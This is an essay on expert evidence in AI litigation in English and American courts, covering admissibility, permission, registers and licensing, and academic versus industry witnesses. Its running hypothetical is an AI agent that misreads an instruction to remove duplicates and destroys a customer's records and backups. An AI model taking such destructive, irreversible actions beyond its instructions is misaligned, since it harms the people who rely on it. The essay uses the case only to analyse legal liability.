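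*Kent* does not bind the High Court, and the tribunal that decided it hears competition cases under its own rules, which take account of Part 35 but do not copy it. *Darby*, as a master's decision, does not bind the High Court either, so a High Court judge could follow either case. Pamplin's *Expert witness* (2023) discusses *Kent* together with *Re C*, a family case about an unregulated psychologist, and concludes that a person can be an expert without a regulator as long as courts remain vigilant.

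### Is AI safety organised enough?

Several facts count against recognising AI safety as a field of expertise. No institution sets its standards or rules of conduct, and the British government found that even the related business of checking AI systems lacked a consensus on best practice. Its researchers have no common training, and they disagree about which dangers matter and sometimes about whether those dangers exist. If two researchers disagree about whether a test was necessary, a judge may have no outside standard for choosing between their personal opinions, which was the master's concern in *Darby*.

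The case for admitting expert evidence on AI safety starts with the wording of *Bonython*, under which knowledge or experience may be organised *or* recognised. AI safety researchers publish their methods, and others repeat the tests and criticise them. The larger developers publish policies on how they test models before release. Disagreement among experts does not disqualify them, because Part 35 assumes they will disagree and requires them to tell the court when they do. The 2026 Legal Statement on AI liability, which experienced practitioners helped to draft, also expects expert evidence to serve as a yardstick for the standard of care, and so presupposes that such evidence is admissible.

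The better view is that "AI safety" is too broad for a court to accept or reject as a single field. A witness on question (a), what made the model act as it did, would rerun the agent under controlled conditions. That is ordinary computer science and software engineering, which a court should have little difficulty recognising. A witness on question (b), what careful developers did, would be describing an industry, and *Kent* suggests that experience of an industry can be enough if the witness is rigorous about it. *Darby* poses the main risk to this evidence, especially once the witness moves from what developers did to what they ought to have done.

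Whether a court admits expert evidence on question (c), how likely the harm looked beforehand, could depend on the kind of estimate. Most judges would probably admit an estimate of how often agents delete data, because it can draw on incident reports and repeated tests. They would probably doubt a forecast that advanced AI will escape human control, which has no comparable record of past outcomes. A judge could reasonably find that no reliable body of knowledge yet supports such a forecast, however many distinguished people make it.

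### Getting permission

Admissible expert evidence still needs the court's permission. Rule 35.1 restricts expert evidence to what is "reasonably required to resolve the proceedings". In *British Airways v Spencer*, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal quoted in *Kent*, Mr Justice Warren said that the court must allow an expert if it cannot decide an issue without one. If an expert would merely help, he said, the judge weighs the benefit against factors such as the value of the claim, the cost of the evidence, who will pay for it, and any delay to the trial.

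A claim for £10 million in lost data could therefore justify experts that a claim for £60,000 could not. Even rich litigants face limits on expert evidence. In *Kent*, the tribunal refused to let Apple add a professor who specialised in the economics of digital markets, because his work would overlap with that of the two competition economists Apple was already allowed. A customer who wants both a professor and a former release manager should explain that the professor will deal with causation and the manager with industry practice.

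Under rule 35.4, a party asking for permission must estimate the cost, identify the field and the issues, and name the expert where practicable. Permission then covers only that expert or that field. In an AI case, naming the field as "AI safety" invites the objection that no such body of expertise exists. "Pre-release testing of AI agents for destructive actions" fits the dispute, but so few people do it that the developer could argue it describes a job rather than a field of expertise. "Software testing" is well recognised, but the developer may object that the witness has only tested language models. Something like "the testing and evaluation of AI systems" is probably the best compromise.

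The expert's written report must meet the requirements in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35*. It must give the expert's qualifications, though no minimum applies, and list the literature relied on. If somebody else ran a test, the report must identify that person, give their qualifications, and say whether the expert supervised the work. A professor whose doctoral student reran the agent 100 times therefore cannot present the results as her own. If opinion in the field varies, the expert must summarise the range of views and give reasons for their own. The expert must also say when a question falls outside their expertise, which is useful in AI safety because the field has no agreed boundaries.

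Rule 35.3 requires an expert to help the court on matters within her expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays her. A doctor who ignored it might have to answer to a professional regulator, but AI safety researchers have no such regulator. They must still sign a statement of truth, and could face proceedings for contempt of court if they knowingly signed something false.

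### Joint experts, meetings, hot tubs and assessors

English judges have several ways to make expert evidence cheaper or easier to test. The simplest is a single joint expert, whom both sides instruct. If they cannot agree on one, the court can choose from a list they prepare. The Ministry of Justice tells judges to consider, among other things, whether the subject is a "substantially established area of knowledge" or is likely to produce a range of opinion. The standard of care in AI safety is clearly not established in this sense, and a single expert's school of thought could decide the case. But a joint expert could still handle a narrower task, such as rebuilding the customer's system, rerunning the agent and reporting how often it deletes the backups. The court can give directions about any experiments the joint expert wants to run.

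If one party has information that the other cannot reasonably get, the judge can also use rule 35.9 to order the first party to record it in a document and give the other side a copy. The document must describe the underlying facts, tests and assumptions in enough detail for the other side to interpret them. This may be more useful than another expert to a customer whose expert has never seen the developer's internal test results.

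Where each side has its own expert, the judge can order the experts to meet, usually without lawyers present. Afterwards they sign a statement of what they agree and disagree on, with brief reasons. Their agreement does not bind the parties unless the parties say so. In the deleted-records case, the experts might agree that the agent destroyed the backups in 30 of 100 reruns and disagree only about whether the missing test would have revealed the problem. They might also discover that they had been using "test" to mean different things, since the field has no settled vocabulary.

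At trial, the judge can question experts from similar disciplines together, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. The judge asks each expert for a view on each issue in turn, and may invite one expert to comment on the other's answer or question the other directly. The lawyers ask their questions afterwards. This could help a witness who has no degree but knows the system in detail, because a professor who has misunderstood the agent's permissions will find it difficult to hide the mistake from her. It could also favour whichever expert talks better. The tribunal in *Kent* worried that extra experts would make the session too long and fragmented.

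The least common tool is an assessor, a person with skill and experience in the subject who assists the judge. The court must tell the parties the proposed assessor's name and qualifications at least 21 days before the appointment, and the parties then have seven days to object. They receive copies of any report the assessor writes, but nobody may question the assessor on it. That seems risky in a field this contested, since an assessor with strong views on AI could influence the judge without having to defend those views.

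A private briefing is a gentler alternative. Hodge recalls a case about whether the layers of a motorway had bonded properly, in which both sides agreed that an independent road engineer could teach him the uncontroversial physics before the trial. He found this very valuable but was still relieved when the parties settled. In an AI case, a similar briefing might explain how a language model turns text into commands without addressing who was at fault.

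### Why English judges argue about weight

American judges exclude experts partly to protect juries. English civil cases have no jury, except in a few kinds of claim such as false imprisonment, and the judge who rules on the evidence has often already read it. In *Brendon*, the trial judge heard all the evidence and ruled on its admissibility only in his final judgment. Excluding a witness at that stage means little more than that the judge must disregard what he has already heard.

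The Law Gazette's *Evidence* reports that Evans-Lombe likewise held in *Barings* that the modern approach was to control expert evidence through weight rather than admissibility. He said this applied even when the expert addressed the final question of negligence, provided the judge remembered that the answer was his alone. The judges in *Kennedy* also thought there was less danger of an expert having too much influence over an experienced judge, but they still saw a need for regulation.

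An English judge would have had less reason to worry that Stuart Russell's estimates of the risk of human extinction would frighten anyone. She could have refused permission for that evidence because it was not needed to resolve a dispute about a charity. If it had been admitted, she could have given it no weight and said so in her judgment.

This mostly helps unlicensed witnesses, whose evidence is less likely to be excluded. But once it is admitted, a judge who cannot follow an argument between a self-taught researcher and a professor may still be tempted to prefer the professor. Judges must give reasons, and Foulis notes that under *Kennedy* an expert's conclusion carries no weight without the reasoning behind it, but this is a safeguard only if somebody can spot bad reasoning.

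Sometimes nobody notices an expert's mistake until after the verdict. At Sally Clark's trial for the murder of her two baby sons, the eminent paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow said that the chance of two cot deaths in the family was one in 73 million. Hodge explains that this figure was calculated as if the deaths were unrelated, when a shared genetic condition could have made both more likely. The jury convicted Clark, who later won her appeal, largely because of the pathologist's failings. An AI expert could make the same mistake as Meadow by multiplying the chance that an agent deletes the records by the chance that it deletes the backups, when one misread instruction causes both. A judge sitting alone might miss the mistake as easily as a jury, unless the other side's expert knows enough to point it out.

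## Rules that admit only licensed or registered experts

English family courts must now use regulated experts in most new cases about children, and some American states let only a licensed doctor testify that another doctor was careless. Lawmakers who want to keep unqualified people from testifying about AI could well copy one of these rules. But registration does not stop an expert from being wrong, since Sir Roy Meadow was on the medical register when he gave a jury a wrong figure for cot deaths.

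### A title that anyone may use

In England anyone may call themselves a psychologist. The law protects nine narrower titles, including "clinical psychologist" and "educational psychologist", and the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) keeps a register of the people who may use them. "Chartered psychologist" is reserved for people whom the British Psychological Society considers properly qualified. But "child psychologist", "consultant psychologist" and even "expert psychologist" have no specific meaning, as the Court of Appeal pointed out in *H (Children)* (2026). "AI safety researcher" has no specific meaning either, and the field has no protected title that a lawyer could look for instead.

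Family courts ask psychologists to assess parents and children, and the psychologists' reports can determine where a child lives. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New family court rules spark hope* reports that Melanie Gill, an unregulated expert, assessed families for "parental alienation", the disputed idea that one parent has turned a child against the other. According to the Bureau, her advice led courts to remove at least a dozen children from their mothers, sometimes despite findings that the father was abusive.

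### From *Re C* to *Re Y*

In February 2023, Sir Andrew McFarlane, then the head of the family courts, ruled on the instruction of unregulated experts in *Re C (‘Parental Alienation’; Instruction of Expert)* (McFarlane, 2023). Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judge issues guidance on instruction of un-regulated psychologists in Family Court* reports that a mother wanted to reopen findings a judge had made in 2021, mainly because she objected to the expert. McFarlane dismissed her appeal and held that it was not for the court to prohibit the instruction of unregulated experts, as the Law Gazette reported. He found the open use of "psychologist" unhelpful, according to Fiona Bruce's *Guidance in Re C [2023] EWHC345 (Fam) for Instructing Unregulated Psychologists*, but left any tighter regulation to the profession and Parliament. The mother had to pay about £46,000 in costs, which should discourage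 others from waiting until after judgment to question an expert's credentials.

McFarlane did allow judges to accept a psychologist's registration under a protected title as sufficient qualification within that field of practice. He called registration a "kitemark", after the British quality mark for products. Unregistered psychologists could still testify, but had to give the court a short, clear statement of their expertise. He pointed out that judges and lawyers are lay readers who learn little from a "diffuse and unstructured" CV. An AI researcher whose CV is mostly blog posts and job titles would benefit from giving the court a similar statement.

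The Family Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the family court rules, then proposed stricter ones. Its *Consultation on the standards required for expert witnesses* (2025) gave two main reasons. Unregulated experts did not have to meet any professional body's standards, and parents had no proper way to complain about them. The Bar Council replied that it was hard to see why new rules were necessary if judges followed the existing guidance. But the family barrister Lucy Reed told the Bureau that lawyers and judges had not been checking CVs consistently.

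In February 2026 McFarlane set aside findings of parental alienation and emotional abuse that another judge had based on Gill's evidence, according to *Re Y (Experts and Alienating Behaviour)* (2026) by 4PB, the barristers' chambers involved. Those findings had led to the removal of two children, then aged 12 and 9, from their mother, who had been separated from them for nearly six years.

In *Re Y (Experts and Alienating Behaviour)*, McFarlane (2026) told judges not to permit a "psychologist" who was neither registered nor chartered to act as an expert unless there were clear reasons, such as nobody registered or chartered being reasonably available. The Court of Appeal endorsed this guidance three weeks later in *H (Children)*. The guidance was close to the ban McFarlane had declined to impose in *Re C*, but it still covered only psychologists.

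### What the 2026 rules require

The Family Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2026 came into force on 20 July 2026 and cover every kind of expert in children's cases begun on or after that date. Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, says in *Only regulated experts permitted in children proceedings* (2026) that no procedural rule had previously required an expert witness to be regulated.

Under the new rule 25.5A, the court may generally give permission only for evidence from a "regulated expert". EWI's *Podcast Episode 32*, a page from the Expert Witness Institute, sets out the definition. An expert can meet it in any of three ways:

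- A statutory UK body, such as the HCPC, regulates the expert.
- The expert belongs to a register that the Professional Standards Authority for Health and Social Care has accredited.
- The expert answers to one of the legal regulators approved under the Legal Services Act 2007.

The rule exempts international social workers and cases about financial provision for a child. It also exempts "technical experts", who give evidence on digital forensics, DNA testing, handwriting analysis or toxicology testing. The solicitor in *Silverlock*, who had taught himself to compare handwriting, could therefore testify in a children's case today.

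The exemption for technical experts was added late and does not appear in the draft rule in the Family Procedure Rule Committee's *Unregulated Experts FPRC Update*. Responses to the consultation raised the question of forensic experts, and the Family Procedure Rule Committee's April minutes (2026) record a decision to exempt them rather than try to adapt the rule to them.

A judge may also allow an unregulated expert if no regulated one is available. According to the Transparency Project's *the end of unregulated expert witnesses in family courts* (2026), this means either that only an unregulated expert can resolve the issue or that waiting for a regulated one would cause significant delay that is not in the child's best interests. The judge must then give reasons, including what the parties did to find a regulated expert and why the chosen expert meets the family courts' published standards.

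Reed told the Bureau that the rule makes it "practically impossible" to instruct the kind of unregulated psychologist who had caused concern, but leaves room for specialists in niche disciplines. In *About time too…* (2026), on her blog Pink Tape, she expected somebody to try to get past the hurdles but thought most people would be put off. Jaime Craig, who chairs the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK, saw no need for any exception for psychologists.

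Craig also objected to the registers that the Professional Standards Authority accredits. These are voluntary, so someone who is struck off can keep working under the same title. The Transparency Project called this kind of regulation "largely toothless". It added that even HCPC registration does not show that a psychologist can carry out a good court assessment, which is very different from ordinary clinical work.

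For AI safety, the most relevant part of this history concerns the experts who may be needed to value pensions in a divorce, some of whom belong to professions without statutory regulation. The Family Procedure Rule Committee left financial cases out of its proposal because the rule could have obstructed parties who wanted "legitimate experts who are unable to become regulated". Rhys Taylor, a barrister on the committee, questioned this in April 2026, saying that unregulated pension experts had caused problems too. The chair replied that the concern in financial cases was often the quality of the work as much as the lack of regulation. According to the committee's *May 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), it dropped the idea a month later because there was no clear need for it or not enough appetite.

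An AI safety researcher resembles the pension expert more than the unregulated psychologist. The psychologist could have been expected to join an existing register, so a court could infer something from her failure to do so. A court cannot draw that inference about an AI safety researcher, because there is no register for her to join.

### Registered, and still outside their field

*H (Children)* shows that a register helps little if nobody reads the entry. In 2022 a family court approved the instruction of "Graham Flatman, psychologist" to assess a mother and her three children. The HCPC regulated Flatman, but he was facing a hearing over an earlier case, in which a parent complained that he had carried out a clinical assessment without being registered or qualified to do so. He disclosed the hearing when he accepted the new instructions, and an email from his practice mentioned it in a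 note at the bottom, but nobody told the parents or the court.

Flatman gave evidence in March 2023, and the judge made care orders. The HCPC upheld the earlier complaint seven months later and eventually suspended him for six months. The mother appealed on the ground that he had acted outside his expertise, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal. On its face, the 2026 definition would not have kept him out, because it requires an expert to be regulated but does not require the regulation to cover the question in the case. The separate standards for experts in children's cases do require relevant competence, but they already existed when the court instructed him.

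Doctors can overreach in the same way. *Pool v General Medical Council* (2014) concerned a consultant psychiatrist who had given expert evidence about a paramedic's fitness to work. A disciplinary panel found that he was not an expert in general adult psychiatry, and the High Court upheld its finding of misconduct. In 2017 the psychiatrist Keith Rix and two colleagues argued against a broad reading of the case that would confine doctors to the specialty on their register entry, because the case had not changed the law on who counts as an expert. That seems right, since a disciplinary panel does not decide what evidence a court may hear.

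Flatman and Pool at least had regulators who could hear complaints about them and impose penalties that other experts would notice. An AI safety researcher who claimed to know more than she did would probably lose some standing among her colleagues, but no regulator could suspend her.

### The carbon-credit trial

The best-known recent English example of an unqualified expert involved carbon credits, a field that, like AI safety, had no obvious credential to check. A carbon credit represents a quantity of greenhouse gas that someone has avoided emitting or removed from the air. In 2019 eight men were on trial at Southwark Crown Court in London, accused of defrauding people who had bought the credits as an investment. The prosecution's expert, Andrew Ager, had given evidence in earlier fraud trials. Under questioning, he conceded that he had no academic qualifications and had not read any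 books on carbon credits. The judge ruled that he was not "an expert of suitable calibre", and the trial collapsed.

Courts did not need to insist on a degree to exclude Ager, because the existing test of study or experience was enough once somebody applied it. A degree in, say, economics would not have shown that he understood the market in carbon credits, and a trader without one might have understood it very well. The failure was that police and prosecutors had kept using him without asking basic questions, such as what he had read and what records he had kept.

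The same thing could easily happen with AI. Demand for experts will probably grow faster than supply, and a lawyer who cannot judge a witness's knowledge may treat previous court appearances as proof of it. Each appearance then makes the next one easier to get. A register might stop this if the people running it checked what applicants knew before admitting them.

### American rules for medical experts

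Section 600.2169 of Michigan's compiled laws, one of the stricter American rules, applies to anyone who testifies about the standard of care in a medical malpractice case. The witness must have a health professional's licence from Michigan or another state. If the defendant is a specialist, the witness must have specialised in the same field when the events took place, and if the defendant is board-certified in it, the witness must be too. The witness must also have spent most of their working time in the year before those events practising or teaching in that field.

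Supporters of such rules want doctors to answer to their peers, not to people who testify for a living or gave up practice long ago. But the rules can exclude someone who knows more than the defendant's peers do. A cardiologist may understand a heart drug better than any family doctor, but if she practises only cardiology, she cannot tell a Michigan jury how carefully a family doctor should have prescribed it.

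Other statutes require a licensed professional's support early in a case. In New Jersey, someone who sues a doctor, lawyer, accountant, architect or engineer for malpractice must produce an affidavit of merit, a sworn statement that the defendant's work probably fell below professional standards. The affidavit is due within 60 days of the defendant's answer to the claim, though a judge may allow another 60, and the claim usually fails without it. Outside medicine, the signer must have a licence and relevant expertise, shown by board certification or at least five years of practice mainly in that area.

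These affidavits may now matter less in federal court. In *Berk v. Choy* (2026), the Supreme Court held that Delaware's affidavit requirement for medical claims does not apply in federal cases because it conflicts with the federal rules on how a lawsuit begins.

### Each rule in the deleted-records case

None of these rules applies to the customer whose backups disappeared. The English rule covers only children's cases, where an AI researcher might appear if, for example, separated parents disagreed about whether a chatbot was harming their child. The American rules protect members of listed professions, and AI development is not listed. But suppose a legislature extended each rule to claims against AI developers.

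A machine-learning professor, a laboratory researcher, a philosopher and a self-taught researcher would all fail the English definition of a regulated expert. Oddly, a solicitor with a casual interest in AI would meet it, because a legal regulator supervises her. She would still have to show that she knew something about AI agents.

With the exception added, the rule would exclude hardly anyone. The customer's lawyer would say that no regulated expert on AI agents exists, and the judge would have to agree. The judge's duty to give reasons would still make it harder to admit another expert like Ager. The family courts' standards require an expert to have been active in the area, to have enough experience of the issues in the case, and to know the breadth of current practice or opinion. A judge could apply all of these to an AI researcher without consulting a register, and would have to write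 down the conclusion.

The English exemption for digital forensics would help with part of question (a), what made the model do it. Someone who recovered the agent's logs from the customer's computers would probably be a technical expert, but someone who reran the model to find out why it had misread the instruction might not be, even though the two jobs overlap and one person could do both.

Michigan's licence requirement would exclude every witness on question (b), what careful developers did. Its requirement of recent work is more attractive, because companies have changed how they test agents within a few years, and a witness who last prepared a release in 2023 may be describing practices that careful developers have since abandoned. Michigan also measures recent work from the time of the events rather than the trial, which suits a question about what was careful at that time.

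A rule requiring recent experience would favour the defendant. Most people who were testing agents for a living in the year before the deletion worked for the developer or one of its competitors, and many will have signed confidentiality agreements. The rule would exclude the former release manager if she had left the industry eighteen months before the deletion, even if the test at issue had not changed since. It seems better to treat recent experience as a reason to give a witness's testimony more weight than to require it before she can testify.

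An affidavit of merit requirement would do the most damage to the customer's case. The customer would have to find a licensed AI professional, and none exist. Five years of practice would also be hard to find in a field whose products are barely older than that. The affidavit would be due before the customer had seen most of the developer's internal records. New Jersey eases this problem by accepting a different sworn statement from a plaintiff when the defendant has withheld important records. But in the deleted-records case, the customer might not know which records to ask for.

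### Who would keep the register?

All these difficulties come from demanding a credential that does not exist, so the obvious response is to create one. The most ambitious way would be to license individual AI engineers, as states license the engineers who design bridges. Courts could then start by checking whether an expert has a licence, as they do with doctors. Emma Logan of BCS made part of this argument when she contrasted AI assurance with medicine. Engineers who could lose their licence might also find it easier to refuse an order to skip a safety test.

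In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society in computer science, opposed licensing software engineers, saying that it was premature and would not solve the problem of unreliable software. The objection is stronger for AI safety, because an examination has to test settled knowledge and experts have not settled which tests an AI agent should pass before release. The examiners would probably come from the few companies that know most about the subject, and could turn their own practices into the standard of care. Licensing would also shut out many self-taught researchers unless the licensing body accepted experience in place of a degree.

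Some calls to license AI would not help courts choose witnesses. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Those licences would cover companies and their models, so courts could not use them to judge what an individual employee knows.

A more modest option is to accredit the organisations that test AI systems. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed letting the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety and giving developers that obtained certificates some legal protection. An accredited evaluator would have trained staff, written procedures and records that the other side could inspect, which would help a court with reliability as well as qualification. Forensic laboratories already work this way. England has had a statutory code for forensic science since 2023, and a court may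 take a breach into account but need not exclude the evidence.

Accreditation suits question (a) best, because rerunning an agent under controlled conditions is laboratory work. It would be less help to a witness on industry practice, and no help to an independent researcher without an organisation. Evaluators also depend on developers for fees and access to unreleased models, so an accredited evaluator might hesitate to testify against a developer. The British government said in its roadmap that the market was too immature for this kind of accreditation.

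The remaining option is the voluntary register that BCS and its partners are considering. It would cost little and could admit people on the strength of their experience. As a membership body, BCS would gain influence from running the register, but it also has experience in assessing people who work in computing. The family courts' experience suggests two precautions. Each entry should specify what the person is competent to do, because a judge could learn no more from the title "AI professional" than from "psychologist". The register also needs an independent body to check how it handles complaints, although striking someone off a voluntary register would not stop them from working.

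Courts would then have to decide what absence from the register meant. *Re C* offers a better model for AI safety than the 2026 rules. Under it, registration was enough to show that a psychologist was qualified in a particular field, but an unregistered psychologist could still qualify by explaining clearly what she knew. A court could take the same approach to AI safety while the register was nearly empty, and give registration more weight as people joined. However, busy judges might start treating registration as compulsory before the best researchers had any reason to sign up.

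## Machine-learning academics and laboratory safety researchers as witnesses

The judge in the deleted-records case has no register to consult, so has to compare what each witness knows with the opinion they want to give. Suppose the customer's lawyer proposes two people. One is a professor of machine learning who has published for fifteen years on how language models follow instructions, but has never prepared a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) for release. The other is a safety researcher who has spent four years at one of the defendant's competitors, testing agents before release. She has published two papers and is bound by a confidentiality agreement.

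Both should qualify to give some opinions. Which ones depends partly on how the judge describes their field.

### A broad field or a narrow one

If the court defines the field as "AI", both witnesses qualify easily, and so does a professor who has spent his career on image recognition. If it defines the field as "pre-release testing of AI agents for destructive actions", the safety researcher still qualifies but that professor probably does not. Lawyers therefore tend to describe the field broadly for their own witnesses and narrowly for the other side's.

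Courts can avoid much of this argument by looking at the subject of the testimony. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court did so in *Social Media Cases* (2025), in which young people say that Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google designed their platforms in harmful ways. The companies tried to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on whether the platforms can damage mental health. They objected that one of them, Drew Cingel, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, was neither a psychologist nor an expert in software development.

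Kuhl replied that expertise is "relative to the subject" and does not depend on formal education or certificates. A witness who knows only a "vaguely related" field does not qualify, but Cingel had studied the effects of social media on adolescents for more than a decade. By that reasoning, a professor who works on language models should qualify to explain how an agent interprets an instruction, but one who works on image recognition might not.

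Cingel also wanted to testify that the companies had failed to act reasonably. Kuhl rejected the objection to his qualifications without explaining why a scholar of children and media would know how a careful software company behaves. Another judge might ask for that explanation, and a machine-learning professor who moves from explaining the agent to criticising its developer should be prepared to explain how they know what a careful developer would do.

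A judge learns almost nothing about a witness from a field as broad as "police policies and practices", but a very narrow field may have hardly anybody in it. The social media plaintiffs also called Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer. According to their lawyers, Meta had estimated that fewer than ten people in the world had his qualifications, and that most of them had retired or worked for its competitors. If courts demanded qualifications that rare, every suitable witness might work for the industry the plaintiff was suing.

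It seems best to define the field separately for each opinion. The professor could testify on how language models interpret instructions, and the researcher on how developers test agents before release. American judges have some room to admit a witness who isn't a specialist, since *Cedar Lodge* treated a lack of specialisation as generally affecting the weight of the testimony rather than its admissibility. In England the lawyer has to consider the field earlier, because the court's permission covers only the expert or field named in it.

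### What the judges' guide asks of an AI expert

US federal judges now have advice that favours the narrower description. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, tell them to examine "the specific AI application (as opposed to AI generally)". The guide is a new chapter in the manual on scientific evidence that the Federal Judicial Center distributes to the federal judiciary. Baker and Hobart, both law professors, reason that AI systems differ in design, training data and purpose, and that many change over time. A judge may therefore need to know how a system performed at the time in dispute, and earlier rulings about other systems may be of little help.

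The guide lists questions that a qualified witness should be able to answer, among them:

- What did its developers train the system to identify, and how does it weigh what it finds?
- How often does it go wrong, and how do those error rates relate to this case?
- How has anyone checked its accuracy, and do they keep checking?
- What are its biases?

A witness who cannot answer, the guide suggests, "may not be qualified to address the application at issue".

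Judges probably should not apply this suggestion strictly. Doing so would disqualify most professors at the start of a case, because only the developer has most of the answers. Baker and Hobart hedge the suggestion with "might" and "perhaps", and they were writing mainly about AI output offered as evidence, such as a facial recognition match. It is fair to ask the side relying on a match to bring a witness who understands the software. It is less fair to ask this of the customer in the deleted-records case, because its opponent built the software. The guide also concedes that even engineers may be unable to tell what a neural network is weighing, so no witness could answer everything.

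A professor can also learn about the system during the case. If the judge orders the developer to hand over its training and test records, an expert who knew nothing about this agent at the start may know a good deal about it by the time he writes his report.

Nick Dellefave, a litigator who has written about the guide, advises anyone offering AI evidence to find an expert who can speak credibly about the system's design, training, validation and accuracy. One person may not know all four. According to the guide, a court might have to hear from several of the people who designed and operated a system. The customer might likewise need both the professor and the researcher.

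### Why the model deleted the records

The professor is the stronger witness on question (a). He can explain how a model turns "remove duplicates" into a series of commands, and he knows how to run the controlled experiments needed to answer it. The researcher has seen many agents fail in tests, but she may not know why they failed unless she has also worked on training them.

Kuhl set a similar limit on Béjar's testimony. He had worked on safety at Meta from 2009 to 2015 and advised Instagram from 2019 to 2021. The companies called him "simply a former Meta employee" and pointed out that he was not a doctor, psychologist or statistician. Kuhl found him qualified to say that features such as infinite scroll and frequent notifications encourage excessive use, because he had studied Meta's data on usage and tested ways of reducing it. But she ruled that he could not testify as an expert that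 social media causes depression, eating disorders or other specific conditions.

A job at an AI company qualifies someone to testify about the work they did there. The lawyer has to find out what that work was, because a "safety researcher" could be someone who writes tests, trains models to refuse dangerous requests, or studies how models work internally, and only some of these people could explain the deletion.

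The professor's main difficulty is getting access to the right model under the right conditions. Tesla faced a version of this problem in a case about Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

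Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested other manufacturers' 2019 cars to show that none of them would have prevented the crash. In the first set of tests, the cars approached a target from behind, in daylight, at 25 miles an hour, whereas McGee had hit the side of the Tahoe at night at about 60. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida barred those tests in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) because they differed too much from the crash. Even a well-credentialed professor would face the same objection if he tested a newer version of the agent, or tested the right version without the customer's permissions and backups.

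He would not necessarily need a published study of this exact failure, at least in California. Kuhl relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which an appeal court reinstated the testimony of three experts who attributed a railway worker's lymphoma to diesel exhaust. The trial judge had excluded them partly because no study stated that conclusion. The appeal court said that some questions are too new or too specific for published studies to have addressed, and that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose their day in court for that reason. The first businesses to lose their records to an AI agent could make a similar argument.

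### What careful developers did

To answer question (b), the professor has to show how he knows what happens inside companies where he has never worked. The Autopilot case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, seems the obvious place to look for a ruling on this. The plaintiffs called Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University whom their lawyers described as an "autonomous systems and artificial intelligence safety expert", and Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents.

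Tesla challenged both witnesses' opinions, mainly as unreliable, but not their qualifications, and Bloom took only a sentence to find each of them qualified. The ruling is therefore weak authority on whether an academic needs industry experience. It does suggest that Tesla's lawyers thought a professor's opinions were easier to attack than a professor's qualifications.

Bloom's treatment of the opinions is more useful, because it shows how an outsider can prove what an industry did. Cummings said that Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on where Tesla had not designed it to work. She pointed out that:

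- Tesla's own manual said Autopilot's steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads
- General Motors and Ford did not let their systems operate outside suitable highways
- federal accident investigators had recommended that Tesla limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for

Tesla replied that the professional bodies that write standards for these systems had not recommended such a limit. Bloom admitted the opinion anyway, because a product can meet industry standards and still be defective.

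Cummings and Moore both also said that Tesla had trained its customers badly. Bloom excluded Moore's opinion because he did not say what the training should have covered, what standard it fell below, or why more of it would have helped. Moore said he had spoken to more than 50 Tesla customers who had received no training, but those conversations could not show what good training would have involved. Bloom admitted Cummings's opinion, which drew on McGee's testimony, admissions by Tesla's experts that drivers learned mostly by trial and error, a National Safety Council programme on confusing driver-assistance features, and other manufacturers' plans to train their dealers.

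According to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*, Cummings told the jury in Miami that Tesla had not done enough to stop drivers misusing Autopilot. A machine-learning professor could try to form an opinion about AI developers in the same way, from published testing policies, safety reports and official recommendations, but would have less to work with. A business that buys access to an AI agent can't check the developer's release tests as easily as a car buyer can find out whether the driver-assistance system switches on along a country road.

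Florida law also made Cummings's task easier. Tesla objected that she could not say how Autopilot should have decided when to warn or brake, and that she had said Tesla's engineers should answer questions about improving it. Bloom held that this did not matter, because Florida's product-defect law requires a plaintiff to show only that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The deleted-records case, by contrast, is a negligence claim about a particular test, so a professor who deferred to the developer's engineers on testing would not be much help.

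A laboratory researcher can supply the experience of industry testing that an academic lacks. Béjar again offers a comparison. After he left Meta in 2021, he ran his own tests of whether Instagram's safety features worked as advertised. The companies attacked the tests as unreliable. Kuhl held that the tests did not need support from academic literature, because Béjar had used the kind of testing that the industry uses. He had run such tests since his first month at Yahoo in 1998. Kuhl's reasoning is close to the *Kumho Tire* standard, which requires experts to be as careful in court as they are at work. However, the companies had not disputed that Béjar's tests followed industry practice. An AI developer's lawyer might well dispute this about a laboratory researcher's tests, because practices differ from one company to the next.

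The researcher's experience, like the former release manager's, comes from one company, but the question is about the industry. The professor might help by comparing the researcher's account with what the other developers have published.

The developer would probably object that a second expert on testing is unnecessary. Tesla made that argument about Cummings and Moore. Bloom compared them to a quarterback and a physicist explaining the best way to throw a football, and declined to exclude either before trial. An English judge, who must consider whether the evidence is reasonably required, might be less willing to allow both.

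### How likely the harm looked

The professor knows the published experiments and incident reports that bear on question (c). The researcher may know about near misses that no company disclosed. The defendant could hardly have learned from a competitor's secret, so these near misses would help the customer only if word had spread among developers or if the defendant's own tests would have revealed the same problem.

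A former employee of the defendant would be a better witness on this question, and might not have to qualify as an expert. Kuhl noted that Béjar could testify as an ordinary witness about Meta's internal discussions of addiction. An engineer who heard colleagues warn that the agent might delete live data could testify about those warnings in the same way.

None of these witnesses could safely tell an American jury that the developer should have known. Kuhl barred another of the plaintiffs' experts, Kara Bagot, from saying the companies knew or should have known they were causing harm, although she found Bagot qualified to testify on whether the platforms' design features cause harm. The professor could instead say how many similar deletions researchers had reported by the release date, and leave the jury to decide what a careful developer would have concluded from them.

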